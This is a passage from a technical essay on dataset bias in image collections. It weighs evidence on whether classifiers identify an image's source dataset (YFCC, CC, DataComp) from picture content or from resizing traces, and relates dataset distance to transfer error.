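One experiment tested whether an image's source dataset can be identified from features learned without dataset labels. It used masked autoencoders (MAEs), which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. A linear classifier trained on the features of an MAE that had seen only ImageNet identified the source of YCD images with 76.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 78.4% when the MAE was trained on the YCD images themselves, again without labels. Training the whole network to identify datasets gave 82.9%, so most of the useful information was already present in general-purpose features.

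This makes it unlikely that the original result depends on an obscure cue that a network finds only when trained to look for it. But it doesn't identify the cue. An MAE learns to reconstruct pixels, so its features may retain traces of image processing as well as information about objects and scenes.

In the other experiment, Liu and He took networks trained to name datasets and tested whether a linear probe on the networks' features could sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories.

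| Training of the frozen network | ImageNet accuracy of the probe (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 6.7 |
| Naming the source: YCD | 27.7 |
| Naming the source: YCD and WIT | 34.2 |
| Naming the source: YCD, WIT and LAION | 34.2 |
| Naming the source: all six | 34.8 |
| MAE | 68.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 |

A network trained only to name datasets thus learned features that help with recognising objects. Liu and He take this as evidence that the differences it found between datasets are related to the content of the pictures. The evidence is moderate. The best score is five times that of random weights, but only about half that of MAE and well under half that of MoCo v3, two methods that learn without labels. Detectors for edges, textures and colours would help a probe recognise objects, but a network could also use them to detect differences in image quality.

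### How people did

Liu and He also gave the YCD task to 20 volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning. Each classified 100 images, one at a time. They had no time limit and could look through as many labelled training images as they wanted.

The 20 participants identified the source dataset correctly 45.4% of the time on average, with a median of 44%. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and two above 50%. With only 100 images per person, luck alone would typically move a score by about five points, so most of these differences mean little. The average is based on 2,000 answers and is clearly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The 14 participants with experience in computer vision did no better than the others.

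These percentages are easier to compare after allowing for lucky guesses. Someone who knew the source of 18 images in 100 and guessed at random on the rest would score about 45%. To match the network's 84.7%, they would have to know the source of 77 in 100.

Participants associated people and scenery with YFCC, and white backgrounds with DataComp. Many of their clues were weak because they fitted more than one dataset. For example, participants mentioned cartoons, products and logos for both CC and DataComp. Fifteen participants called the task difficult and none called it easy.

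Before they knew the result, nine of those with computer vision experience also estimated how well a neural network would do. Two said 60%, six said 80% and one said 90%. The network's score was therefore less surprising to most of them than Liu and He's account suggests, even though they had just found the task hard themselves.

### Why the score is not comparable with 2011

The rise from 39% in 2011 to 84.7% doesn't by itself show that datasets have become more biased, because almost everything else about the test had changed too.

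| | Torralba and Efros, 2011 | Liu and He, 2024 (YCD) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of datasets | 12 | 3 |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Training images per dataset | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Classifier | Linear, using hand-designed image descriptions | Neural network that learns its own features |
| Accuracy | 39% | 84.7% |

Whether the 2011 or the 2024 datasets look more distinctive depends on how one adjusts for the number of datasets. The 2011 classifier was 4.7 times as accurate as guessing and the 2024 network 2.5 times, which makes the older datasets look more distinctive. The order reverses if one calculates how many images in 100 each would have to identify, while guessing the rest, to reach its accuracy. That number is 33 for the 2011 classifier and 77 for the 2024 network.

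The change of classifier causes a deeper problem. Suppose there are *K* datasets with equal numbers of test images, and *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability of drawing image *x* from dataset *i*. An ideal classifier always picks the dataset in which the image is most likely, and its accuracy is

$$A^*=\frac{1}{K}\int \max_i p_i(x)\,dx.$$

*A*\* depends only on the datasets. It is 1/*K* if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A real classifier cannot exceed *A*\*, except by luck in the choice of test images. The 39% accuracy in 2011 therefore means that *A*\* was at least 39%, and it may have been close to 100%. A better classifier gets closer to *A*\* even if the datasets stay the same.

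The neural-network features that Tommasi and colleagues tried in 2015 made the datasets easier to separate, even Bing, Caltech-256 and ImageNet, the three that the linear classifier confused most. The datasets, the sample sizes and the classifier stayed the same, so the improvement did not reflect a change in the datasets' bias.

The amount of training data has a similar effect. Liu and He's scores on the three YCD datasets range from 43.2%, with 10,000 images per dataset and no augmentation, to about 85%, with a million images and augmentation.

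The lower human score in 2024 does not show that datasets have become less biased. The players in Torralba and Efros's laboratories had an easier task than the 2024 volunteers, because they saw especially distinctive images in groups of three.

A fair comparison would use the same network, the same number of datasets and equally large samples from both periods. Liu and He did not run one, and the samples would have to be small because some of the 2011 datasets contain only thousands of images. Their result does show that three of today's web datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp, differ at least enough for a classifier to name the source of about 85% of their images.

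### What Liu and He concluded and left open

Liu and He concluded that the problem of dataset bias "has not been relieved". They say that researchers have built more varied datasets, but also networks that are better at finding the remaining bias. In their view, naming an image's source dataset has become easier because networks have improved, not because datasets have grown more biased. They also measured how well training on one dataset carries over to another, which is more relevant to whether the differences between datasets do any harm.

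Later work extended the test to text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested collections used to train language models. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all contain text from Common Crawl that was cleaned in similar ways, but a classifier identified which dataset a single passage came from with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it scored 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Small differences in how people extract and filter text can therefore make a dataset recognisable, even when the source is the same. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to text written by chatbots and identified, with 97.1% accuracy, which of five had produced a response.

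The main question Liu and He left open is what the networks recognise, and they acknowledged that the exact form of the bias was still unclear. They blurred images, added noise and lowered the resolution. Accuracy stayed well above chance, so they argued that low-level traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou find it puzzling that a network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% on a task where researchers averaged 45.4%. If the differences lay mainly in what the pictures show, one would expect people to do better than such a small network.

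## What gives a dataset away: picture content or image processing

The 7,000-parameter network that outscored people may have learned what the pictures in each dataset tend to show, such as streets, sofas or logos. Or it may have learned low-level traces, the pixel patterns that cameras, compression and resizing leave. Dataset bias concerns what a dataset contains, so the 84.7% accuracy on YCD is evidence of bias only to the extent that the network uses picture content. A network could tell DataComp from YFCC purely by the softness of enlarged thumbnails, even if both datasets showed the same things.

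Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected traces of image processing because the tiny network outperformed people, but people can also miss visible differences. When Zeng and colleagues replaced every image with its average colour, which is just three numbers, a network identified the right source for 48.5% of images. Resizing barely changes an image's average colour, so traces of resizing can't explain this result. The network succeeded mainly because YFCC images are darker than those in CC and DataComp. People can see that a picture is dark, but they are probably bad at judging how much more likely that makes it to come from YFCC.

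### Damaging the images

Liu and He looked for traces of image processing by damaging both the training and validation images, one kind of damage at a time, and training a new network for each.

| Damage to every image | Accuracy on YCD (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7 |
| Random colour changes, weaker / stronger | 81.1 / 80.2 |
| Random noise, weaker / stronger | 77.3 / 75.1 |
| Blur, weaker / stronger | 80.9 / 78.1 |
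| Reduction to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4 |
| Reduction to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4 |

This treatment should destroy most traces of compression and colour rounding, so Liu and He concluded that the networks use more than low-level traces. Their lowest accuracy, 68.4%, is the most telling result because it came from images of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the pixels that the network normally receives. Each pixel stands for a block of roughly 7 × 7 in the normal input, so the network reached this accuracy with the broad layout and colours intact but most finer patterns gone.

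Saleknia and Sabokrou object that such damage removes only fragile traces, and that an image's original size leaves a more durable trace. A thumbnail 100 pixels wide looks blurry throughout when enlarged to 224 pixels, while a photograph 2,000 pixels wide looks sharp when shrunk to the same size. Changing the colours doesn't hide that difference. The objection is much weaker against the low-resolution tests, because a thumbnail and a large photograph look about equally sharp when both are shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

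Liu and He trained a new network on each damaged version, so the scores measure how much information is left in the images. They don't show which information the original network used, because a network that loses one cue can learn another, which Saleknia and Sabokrou compare to Whac-a-Mole. The same limit applies to most of the experiments that follow, including some of Saleknia and Sabokrou's.

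### Keeping one kind of information

To isolate different kinds of information, Zeng and colleagues converted a million images from each of the three datasets into simpler forms, such as outlines or captions, and trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from each form alone. Their reference score on ordinary images was 82.0%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on YCD (%) |
|---|---|
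| The ordinary image | 82.0 |
| Summary of edge directions in small regions | 79.9 |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2 |
| Copy rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2 |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1 |
| Edges | 71.0 |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4 |
| Segmentation map, with each pixel coloured by one of 150 categories | 69.8 |
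| Caption of one paragraph | 66.1 |
| Caption of one sentence | 63.8 |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| New image generated from the one-sentence caption | 58.1 |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| List of the objects present | about 52 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |

The best evidence that content gives a dataset away comes from captions. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture in words, and a language model then predicted the source dataset from the text. The captions carry almost no trace of how a website compressed or resized the photographs, so content alone is enough for an accuracy of about 64% to 66%. After correcting for lucky guesses, an accuracy of 66.1% is equivalent to knowing the source of 49 images in 100, compared with 73 in 100 for the network that saw the ordinary images. Captions therefore preserve about two thirds of the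 network's advantage over guessing.

Image processing could still affect the captions. Image encoders are sensitive to camera and compression traces, and LLaVA might describe a blurry thumbnail differently from a sharp photograph. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that a captioning model has biases of its own. But a short description can carry few such clues. The results for generated images also suggest that picture content gives a dataset away. One image generator made a new picture from each one-sentence caption, so all the pictures had passed through the same software, and a network still identified the source of the original image 58.1% of the time.

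The caption scores probably understate the role of content, because even a paragraph leaves out most of what a picture shows. They also depend on how much the classifier has learned. GPT-4o, given 120 long captions from each dataset as examples, correctly identified the source of 52.9% of 480 new captions. The text model, trained on millions of captions, reached 66.1%.

A list of the objects in an image gives away its dataset less reliably than a caption does. Zeng and colleagues gave a simple statistical model only the objects that a recognition program had found in each image, and it scored about 52%. They got 50.4% with a rule that needs no training, which takes the ImageNet category that a recognition program assigns to the image and picks the dataset where that category is most common. Captions scored 64% to 66%, which suggests that settings, activities and styles also matter.

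Outlines, edges and depth maps gave higher scores than captions. Zeng and colleagues took this to mean that the shapes and spatial arrangement of objects differ strongly between the datasets. That may be true, but these maps, unlike captions, could also preserve information about an image's original size. Zeng and colleagues capped each image's shorter side at 500 pixels, made the maps, and then resized them for the network. Resizing makes a one-pixel edge from a 100-pixel thumbnail thick, while the same edge from a 500-pixel photograph becomes thin or faint. The network could therefore learn line thickness as well as shape.

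Several other results fit either explanation. Fine detail was more useful than coarse structure, but fine detail includes lettering and foliage as well as resizing traces. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into patches 16 pixels wide and shuffled them, accuracy stayed at 80% to 81%, so the network hardly needs the layout of the whole picture. A patch that size can show part of a white background or a letter, but it can also show that the image is slightly blurred.

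The copies rebuilt from a compressed code are ambiguous too. The code has only a sixteenth as many numbers as the image, so encoding probably removes many compression traces, but a soft original will normally still produce a soft copy. Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate image generator on each of the three datasets, and a network could tell which generator had made a new image 77.6% of the time. The generators therefore reproduce their dataset's distinctive look, which could include softness, since a generator trained on many soft images will learn to make them.

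### What YFCC, CC and DataComp typically show

To find out how the content differs, Zeng and colleagues counted objects, searched the captions for recurring topics, and had GPT-4o summarise what was typical of each dataset. They then checked some of the patterns by asking LLaVA yes-or-no questions about the images.

| Dataset | Typical content | Collection rules that probably contributed | Original image size |
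|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Landscapes, streets, sport and groups of people; many different objects per picture | Photographs that Flickr users chose to share; preference for photos with a recorded location; no items marked as screenshots | Narrow range |
| CC | Furnished rooms, clothing, ceremonies and city views; some logos and designs | Web images in JPEG format whose text matched machine-made tags | Above 400 pixels |
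| DataComp | Single products, white backgrounds, logos and text; few people | Web images that matched their captions well and resembled ImageNet | Wide range, with many around 100 pixels |

The objects most indicative of YFCC include traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles. For CC and DataComp, they include dolls, rings, vases, blazers and pictures of websites. CC mixes lively scenes like YFCC's with product pictures like DataComp's.

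YFCC's outdoor character comes mainly from Flickr, where people post landscapes, travel pictures and photographs of events. Thomee and colleagues' own recognition software detected outdoor scenes in 44.3 million of the photos, about three times as many as indoor scenes. They also included as many photos with a recorded location as they could, which may have favoured travel and outdoor pictures. Most of the common cameras in YFCC are digital SLRs, although iPhones were the most popular on Flickr at the time. Thomee and colleagues suspect that Creative Commons licences attract a particular group of photographers.

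CC and DataComp come from web pages, which contain many advertisements and graphics. DataComp's filters then made it more distinctive. Zeng and colleagues suggest that selecting images similar to ImageNet's favours pictures of a single object, and DataComp does have the fewest different objects per image. They also suggest that the CLIP filter favours pictures containing text, which seems plausible because words in a picture often repeat its caption.

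Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes: people and indoor scenes in CC, commercial pictures in DataComp and outdoor views in YFCC. They report that 84% to 86% of the images they checked in each dataset fitted its theme. But they checked only images that a clustering program had already assigned to the right dataset, so the percentages describe the program's clusters more than the datasets. For example, if the program puts outdoor pictures in one cluster and that cluster is matched with YFCC, the YFCC images in it will be outdoor pictures.

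The collection rules also affected image size. Changpinyo and colleagues kept only images larger than 400 pixels for CC. Gadre and colleagues tried a 200-pixel minimum in a separate filter but did not use it for DataComp-1B, so thumbnails could stay. YFCC's narrow range of sizes probably reflects Flickr's default image size.

Content and processing are hard to separate because both result from the same choices. A small image may well be a product thumbnail, so its size is also a clue to what it shows. Gadre and colleagues blurred faces in DataComp for privacy, so a blurred face in a portrait could reveal that the image comes from that dataset.

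### The evidence that networks use image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou found that most of the images misclassified by three networks had original sizes that were common in more than one dataset. This would happen if the networks relied on size, but it could also happen if they relied on content that varies with size. Zeng and colleagues found a similar correlation for content, which is also inconclusive: the network did better on kinds of object that came mostly from one dataset.

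Saleknia and Sabokrou ran a more direct test with meaningless textures. They generated 1,000 textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and 1,000 of 640 × 640 pixels, a size common in CC. They then gave the textures to networks trained on ordinary YCD images.

| Network | Small textures labelled DataComp (of 1,000) | Large textures labelled CC (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 808 | 510 |
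| MViTv2 | 746 | 493 |
| EfficientViT | 831 | 571 |

This is the best evidence for traces, because it tests networks trained on real images and gives them no chance to learn new cues. The textures show no objects or scenes at either size, yet the usual answer changes from DataComp to CC, so the networks clearly respond to original size. But the test can't measure how much size matters when a picture also has content. A network has to give one of three answers, so without content it will use whatever cue remains.

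Saleknia and Sabokrou next tried to remove the traces by shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 × 224, which makes thumbnails and large photographs about equally soft. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9% for ConvNeXt V2, from 86.5% to 68.4% for MViTv2 and from 85.0% to 71.6% for EfficientViT.

These drops are large, but two-step resizing also discards three quarters of the pixels, along with small objects, lettering and textures. Liu and He's reduction to 64 × 64 pixels was harsher and should have removed size traces more thoroughly, yet their network lost only 6.3 points. The most likely reason is that it trained on a million images per dataset, compared with 10,000 in Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments. With enough examples, a network can apparently make up for most of what it loses. Even the networks trained on 10,000 images per dataset were still about twice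 as accurate as guessing.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained networks on residual images. To make one, they shrank an image to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and took the difference between the result and the original. The networks identified an image's source dataset 88.5% to 89.4% of the time, more often than networks trained on ordinary images. Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that resizing alone leaves a strong dataset fingerprint.

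I think this experiment shows less than it seems to. Shrinking an image blurs its edges and fine detail, so the residual image, which is the difference between the two versions, contains them and partly shows the objects in the picture. Zeng and colleagues' classifier scored 79.2% from fine detail alone.

The procedure also makes size easier to detect. A 1,000-pixel photograph loses a lot of detail when it shrinks to 224 pixels, so its residual is strong. A 100-pixel thumbnail is enlarged and then shrunk back, which loses almost no detail, so its residual is nearly blank. The network can therefore detect the original size from the strength of the residual, a much clearer signal than the slight softness of an ordinary resized image. The high scores show that edges and size together identify a dataset very well, but not that networks rely on size as much when given ordinary images.

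Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that accuracy rises with the number of training images because the network can better estimate the range of image sizes in each dataset. But in their own plots, 2,000 images are enough to estimate CC's sizes almost perfectly, so a better estimate can't explain why Liu and He's accuracy kept rising beyond 10,000 images per dataset. A network may still need many images to learn how an image's original size affects its pixels.

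### Grouping images without dataset labels

Any classifier that learns from dataset labels may pick up traces, so Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a measure that doesn't use labels for training:

1. They described each image by its features from DINOv2, a network that learned without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture.
2. They compressed each set of features to 20 numbers.
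3. A standard clustering method, *k*-means, divided the images into three groups of similar images.
4. They matched each group with a dataset in the way that gave the most correct answers.

The method works well where the labels correspond to obvious groups. It scored 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 84.1% on pet breeds. It scored 46.95% on YCD, and larger versions of DINOv2 did no better.

To check that the method ignores image size, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible fine detail. They then tested whether each method could tell the enlarged versions from the originals, which have the same content.

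| Method, using DINOv2 | Source of YCD images (%) | Original or enlarged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Clustering | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Linear probe | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.7 | 95.4 |

The enlargement had no effect on clustering, but both methods that train on labels detected it. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets' separability "largely vanishes" when one measures content alone, though they accept that a score of 46.95% reflects some real difference in content.

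The clustering score is only a minimum for how much the content differs, though their conclusion treats it as a measure of the difference. An ideal classifier might score far higher from content alone, just as one might have scored far above the 39% from 2011. The captions' score of 66.1% is also a minimum, and it is more informative than the 46.95% from clustering because it is higher.

An example shows how clustering can miss a large difference. Suppose two datasets contain four kinds of picture in these proportions:

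| Kind of picture | Dataset A (%) | Dataset B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, with people | 40 | 10 |
| Outdoors, without people | 10 | 40 |
| Indoors, with people | 40 | 10 |
| Indoors, without people | 10 | 40 |

Suppose you could tell two datasets, A and B, apart 80% of the time by answering "A" for pictures with people and "B" for the rest. A clustering algorithm that sorts the pictures into two groups may separate indoor from outdoor pictures instead. If half of each dataset is indoor pictures, those groups will predict the dataset with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Clustering can therefore fail to tell datasets apart even when their content differs greatly.

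*Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025) warns of a known problem with using class labels to judge clustering: the labels may not align with the actual clusters in the data. In the enlargement test, for example, a linear probe on DINOv2's features scored 76.6%, yet clustering found none of the information the probe used. Missing a difference is desirable when it is only a trace of resizing, but clustering could miss a difference in content in the same way.

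Saleknia and Sabokrou anticipated part of this objection and tried between 2 and 10 groups. They expected finer groups to match the datasets more closely if the datasets had hidden differences. They measured the match with normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0% when the groups are unrelated to the datasets and 100% when the two match perfectly. NMI stayed between 6.3% and 7.4% for three to ten groups, so they concluded that the datasets do overlap in content.

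However, a flat NMI can hide a rise in information. If *D* is the dataset and *G* is the group, then

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(D,G)}{H(D)+H(G)}.$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing an image's group reduces uncertainty about its dataset. *H* is the entropy, the uncertainty about the dataset or group before one looks. *H*(*G*) grows with the number of groups, so NMI can stay level only if *I* grows too. If the groups are about equal in size, *H*(*G*) is about log₂ *k* for *k* groups, and one can calculate *I* from the published figures.

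| Number of groups | NMI (%) | Information about the dataset (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.02 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 6.60 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 6.29 | 0.113 |
| 6 | 6.34 | 0.132 |
| 8 | 6.54 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 7.43 | 0.182 |

The information that the groups give about the source rises by about three quarters when the number of groups goes from three to ten. The exact values would be lower if the groups were unequal in size, but the calculation shows that a flat NMI is not evidence against finer differences in content, and smaller groups seem to reveal more about the source.

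Even ten groups capture only a small part of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally common datasets with certainty. The captions contain at least 0.32 bits about the source, three times as much as the three groups provide. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, implies that a classifier needs at least that much information to reach 66.1% accuracy on this task.

### The gap between captions and whole images

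In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, networks identified an image's source dataset with 66.1% accuracy from captions and 82.0% from ordinary images. The 16-point gap could come from content that the captions leave out, processing traces, or both. One can't simply divide the 82% among the cues, because they overlap. A network given both named object boxes and object outlines scored 73.1%, exactly the same as with outlines alone.

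Both content and processing can reveal which dataset an image came from, but the evidence for content goes further. Content alone is enough to identify the source of about two thirds of YCD images, so the datasets differ substantially even when processing is ignored. Because the texture experiment shows that networks also use processing cues, the whole 84.7% should not be treated as a measure of how differently the datasets depict the world.

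A better test would use only images with the same original size, shape and file format, and resize them all the same way. If accuracy stayed close to 82%, resizing traces could not be the main cause. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because matching images by size would also remove some real differences in content. For example, DataComp would lose many of its thumbnails, which probably include many of its product pictures.

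## What follows when two datasets can be told apart

A classifier can identify the source of most images in YFCC, CC and DataComp, so the three datasets are clearly not interchangeable. This may not do any harm, though, because a model trained on one of them might still work well on the other two.

### How far apart the datasets are

Statisticians often measure the difference between two sources of data by total variation distance (TV). Take any kind of image, such as pictures with a white background, and compare its share in datasets *P* and *Q*. TV is the largest gap that any kind *A*, however odd, can produce:

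$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two datasets is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if no image could come from both. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, equivalently define it as the share of one dataset that would have to change for its distribution to match the other's.

This distance fixes how well a classifier can name the source of an image. Suppose a test contains equally many images from *P* and *Q*, and a classifier answers "*P*" for every image in a set *A*. It is right for a share *P*(*A*) of the images from *P* and 1 − *Q*(*A*) of those from *Q*, so its accuracy is

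$$\tfrac12P(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-Q(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P(A)-Q(A)\big).$$

With the best choice of *A*, the last bracket equals TV, so the accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences, and applications* (Guntuboyina, 2010) obtains the same result as a special case of the general formula for *A*\*, the ideal classifier's accuracy on *K* datasets.

A trained classifier can't be more accurate than the ideal one, so its true accuracy sets a lower bound on the TV distance between two datasets. Liu and He's network distinguished ImageNetV2 from ImageNet with 81.8% accuracy, so the distance between those datasets is at least about 0.64, subject to sampling error in the test.

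The size of the difference matters, because with enough data a good test will detect even a trivial one. In an example by Michel and Näf, two distributions differ in only 1% of their mass. A classifier that picked the likelier source for each point, as is usual, did no better than guessing on 10,000 points from each distribution. When it flagged only the points that seemed most likely to come from the altered distribution, 75 did and 13 came from the other, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance.

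The correction for lucky guesses treats a share *q* of each dataset's images as unmistakable and the rest as identical across all *K* datasets, so *q* and the accuracy *A* are related by

$$A=q+\frac{1-q}{K},\qquad q=\frac{KA-1}{K-1}.$$

On YCD, *q* is about 0.77 for the network, 0.49 for captions and 0.18 for people.

Real datasets don't divide so neatly. If every image were exactly four times as likely in one of two datasets as in the other, a classifier could reach 80% without a single unmistakable image. But *q* still has a firm meaning for YCD. Write *m* for the overlap that all three datasets share. Then

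$$3A^*=\mathrm{TV}_{12}+\mathrm{TV}_{13}+\mathrm{TV}_{23}+m.$$

The shared overlap *m* cannot exceed 1 minus the largest of the three distances, so it cannot exceed 1 minus their average. The average is therefore at least (3*A*\* − 1)/2, the value of *q* for the ideal classifier. For YFCC, CC and DataComp, this gives an average distance of at least 0.77. Turning images into captions can lose information about their source but cannot add any, so the captions alone imply an average distance of at least 0.49.

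### A limit on the error, and why it is loose

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a distance between datasets can hurt a model. Let *h* be a model that sorts images into two classes, trained on a source dataset *S* and tested on a target dataset *T*. Their simplest result is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+2\,\mathrm{TV}(S,T)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

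- **ε**ₛ(*h*) and **ε**ₜ(*h*) are the model's error rates on the source and the target.
- **TV(*S*, *T*)** is the distance between the images, ignoring their labels.
- **The last term** measures how often the two labelling rules, *f*ₛ and *f*ₜ, disagree about the same image. It uses whichever dataset gives the smaller figure.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of source images and the labelling rules of the two datasets agree. If the total variation distance between the datasets is 0.1, the model's error on the target is at most 30%. At a distance of 0.77 the limit is 164%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. A tighter proof adds the distance once instead of twice, but still allows an error of 87%.

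TV is so strict because it counts every difference between the images, including those that no object recogniser would respond to. Ben-David and colleagues therefore give a second bound that depends on the set *H* of classifiers that training can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

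- **½*d̂*** compares how often two classifiers in *H* disagree on the source images and on the target images. It is the largest gap that any pair of classifiers produces.
- **The square-root term** allows for having only *m*′ unlabelled images from each dataset. It grows with *d*, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers in *H* are.
- **λ** is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in *H* achieves on the two datasets. If λ is large, no classifier does well on both, and training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good model for the target.

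One can estimate this kind of distance by training a classifier to separate source images from target images, which is dataset classification. For modern networks, though, the bound is no more usable than the first. If *d* is roughly the number of parameters, the square-root term exceeds 100 for a network with 27 million parameters and a million images per dataset, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

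Both results are upper limits. A small limit guarantees that a model will transfer well, but a large one does not mean it will transfer badly. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe a case where the distance is as large as possible and transfer is perfect. The source points lie on one sphere and the target points on a larger one, and the task is to find the flat boundary through the centre that separates two classes. The datasets share no points, so a classifier could always tell which one a point came from. Yet any such boundary has the same error rate on both spheres, so a source example is as useful for training as a target example. The spheres might represent the same photographs at two levels of brightness.

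TV is the same in both directions, so it also cannot show whether transfer is easier in one direction than in the other. Torralba and Efros measured such a difference in 2011. On LabelMe's car test, a SUN09 image was worth 0.91 of a LabelMe image, while on SUN09's test, a LabelMe image was worth 0.41 of a SUN09 image.

### Three test cases

Suppose two datasets are random samples of the same pictures, except that every image in one carries an invisible watermark. A classifier that detects the watermark can identify the source of every image, so the distance is 1. Because the watermark is equally common on dogs, chairs and everything else, it doesn't help identify what a picture shows, and an object recogniser trained on either dataset should do about as well on the other.

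The trace of an image's original size acts partly like such a watermark. Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore want to count only "semantic bias", meaning how well visual content alone separates the datasets. That would remove the watermark problem, but a difference in content can be harmless too. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split COIL-100, the household objects on a black background, by viewing angle. Training images showed each object turned by 0 to 175 degrees, and test images by 180 to 355. Their tests clearly detected the difference, but it did not reduce a classifier's accuracy.

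They found an unplanned example in MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. Its official training and test images are supposed to follow the same distribution, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference is far too large to be chance, yet it did no harm. The results show that detecting a difference and measuring its harm are separate tasks. But these are very easy images, so a change of viewpoint could still be harmful for photographs of furniture.

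Measuring the harm usually requires labels. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) needs the true labels of test images, though they can arrive late. Rabanser and colleagues checked only the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to the new data, so they needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were test images. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies the same principle to a model for tabular data, and counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy on 1,280 examples falls by more than about 4.8 points. Seven of the shifts it examines are harmless by that standard.

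The opposite case is two datasets with the same images but different labels. One team of annotators might write "lawn" where another writes "grass", to use Torralba and Efros's example. The distance between the images is 0, and no classifier can do better than guessing at telling the datasets apart by their images. But if the teams disagree about 30% of the images, a model that has learned the first team's rule perfectly will get 30% wrong by the second team's. Ben-David and colleagues' bounds account for this disagreement. The labelling term in the first bound is 0.3, and λ in the second is at least 0.3, because any answer to a disputed image is wrong in at least one of the datasets.

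Dataset classification ignores labels and captions, so it cannot detect when the same word means different things in two datasets. For example, Shirali and Hardt (2023) point out in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that "puma" is another name for ImageNet's category "cougar", while on the web the word commonly refers to a brand.

A third possibility is that datasets are hard to tell apart because they share a bias. LAION and DataComp, for example, have a common source and similar CLIP filters. If CLIP fails to recognise some object, both filters will tend to discard pictures of it. A classifier could not use the missing pictures to tell the two datasets apart, so a low score in dataset classification would not show that either represents the world well.

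### Transfer between the web datasets

Liu and He also tested transfer directly. Their six datasets have no labels in common, so they could not train an object recogniser on each and compare accuracies, as Torralba and Efros had done. Instead, they used MoCo v3, which learns without labels. The network learns to match two altered versions of each picture and distinguish them from versions of other pictures. The loss is low when it matches them well.

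They trained one network on each dataset and another on a combined set of the same size, with a sixth of the images from each source. The table gives the loss on new images, with the lowest value for each test set in bold.

| Training set | YFCC | ImageNet | WIT | CC | DataComp | LAION | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | **1.76** | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.76 | 2.25 |
| ImageNet | 1.94 | **1.74** | 2.16 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.23 | 2.03 |
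| WIT | 1.97 | 2.00 | **1.74** | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.05 |
| CC | 1.97 | 1.97 | 2.01 | **1.76** | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| DataComp | 2.22 | 2.02 | 2.16 | 1.89 | **1.77** | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| LAION | 2.33 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 1.90 | 1.79 | **1.78** | 2.02 |
| All six combined | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.85 | 1.87 |

On every test set, the network trained on data from the same dataset did best. The average loss was 1.76 when the training and test sets came from the same dataset and 2.10 when they did not, so the pattern found in 2011 persists in web data.

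The table also supports the worry about LAION and DataComp. When a network trained on one was tested on the other, its loss was only about 0.02 higher than that of a network trained on the test dataset. But on YFCC, both networks had higher losses than all the others. The two datasets are nearly interchangeable for training, and networks trained on either do similarly poorly on Flickr photographs.

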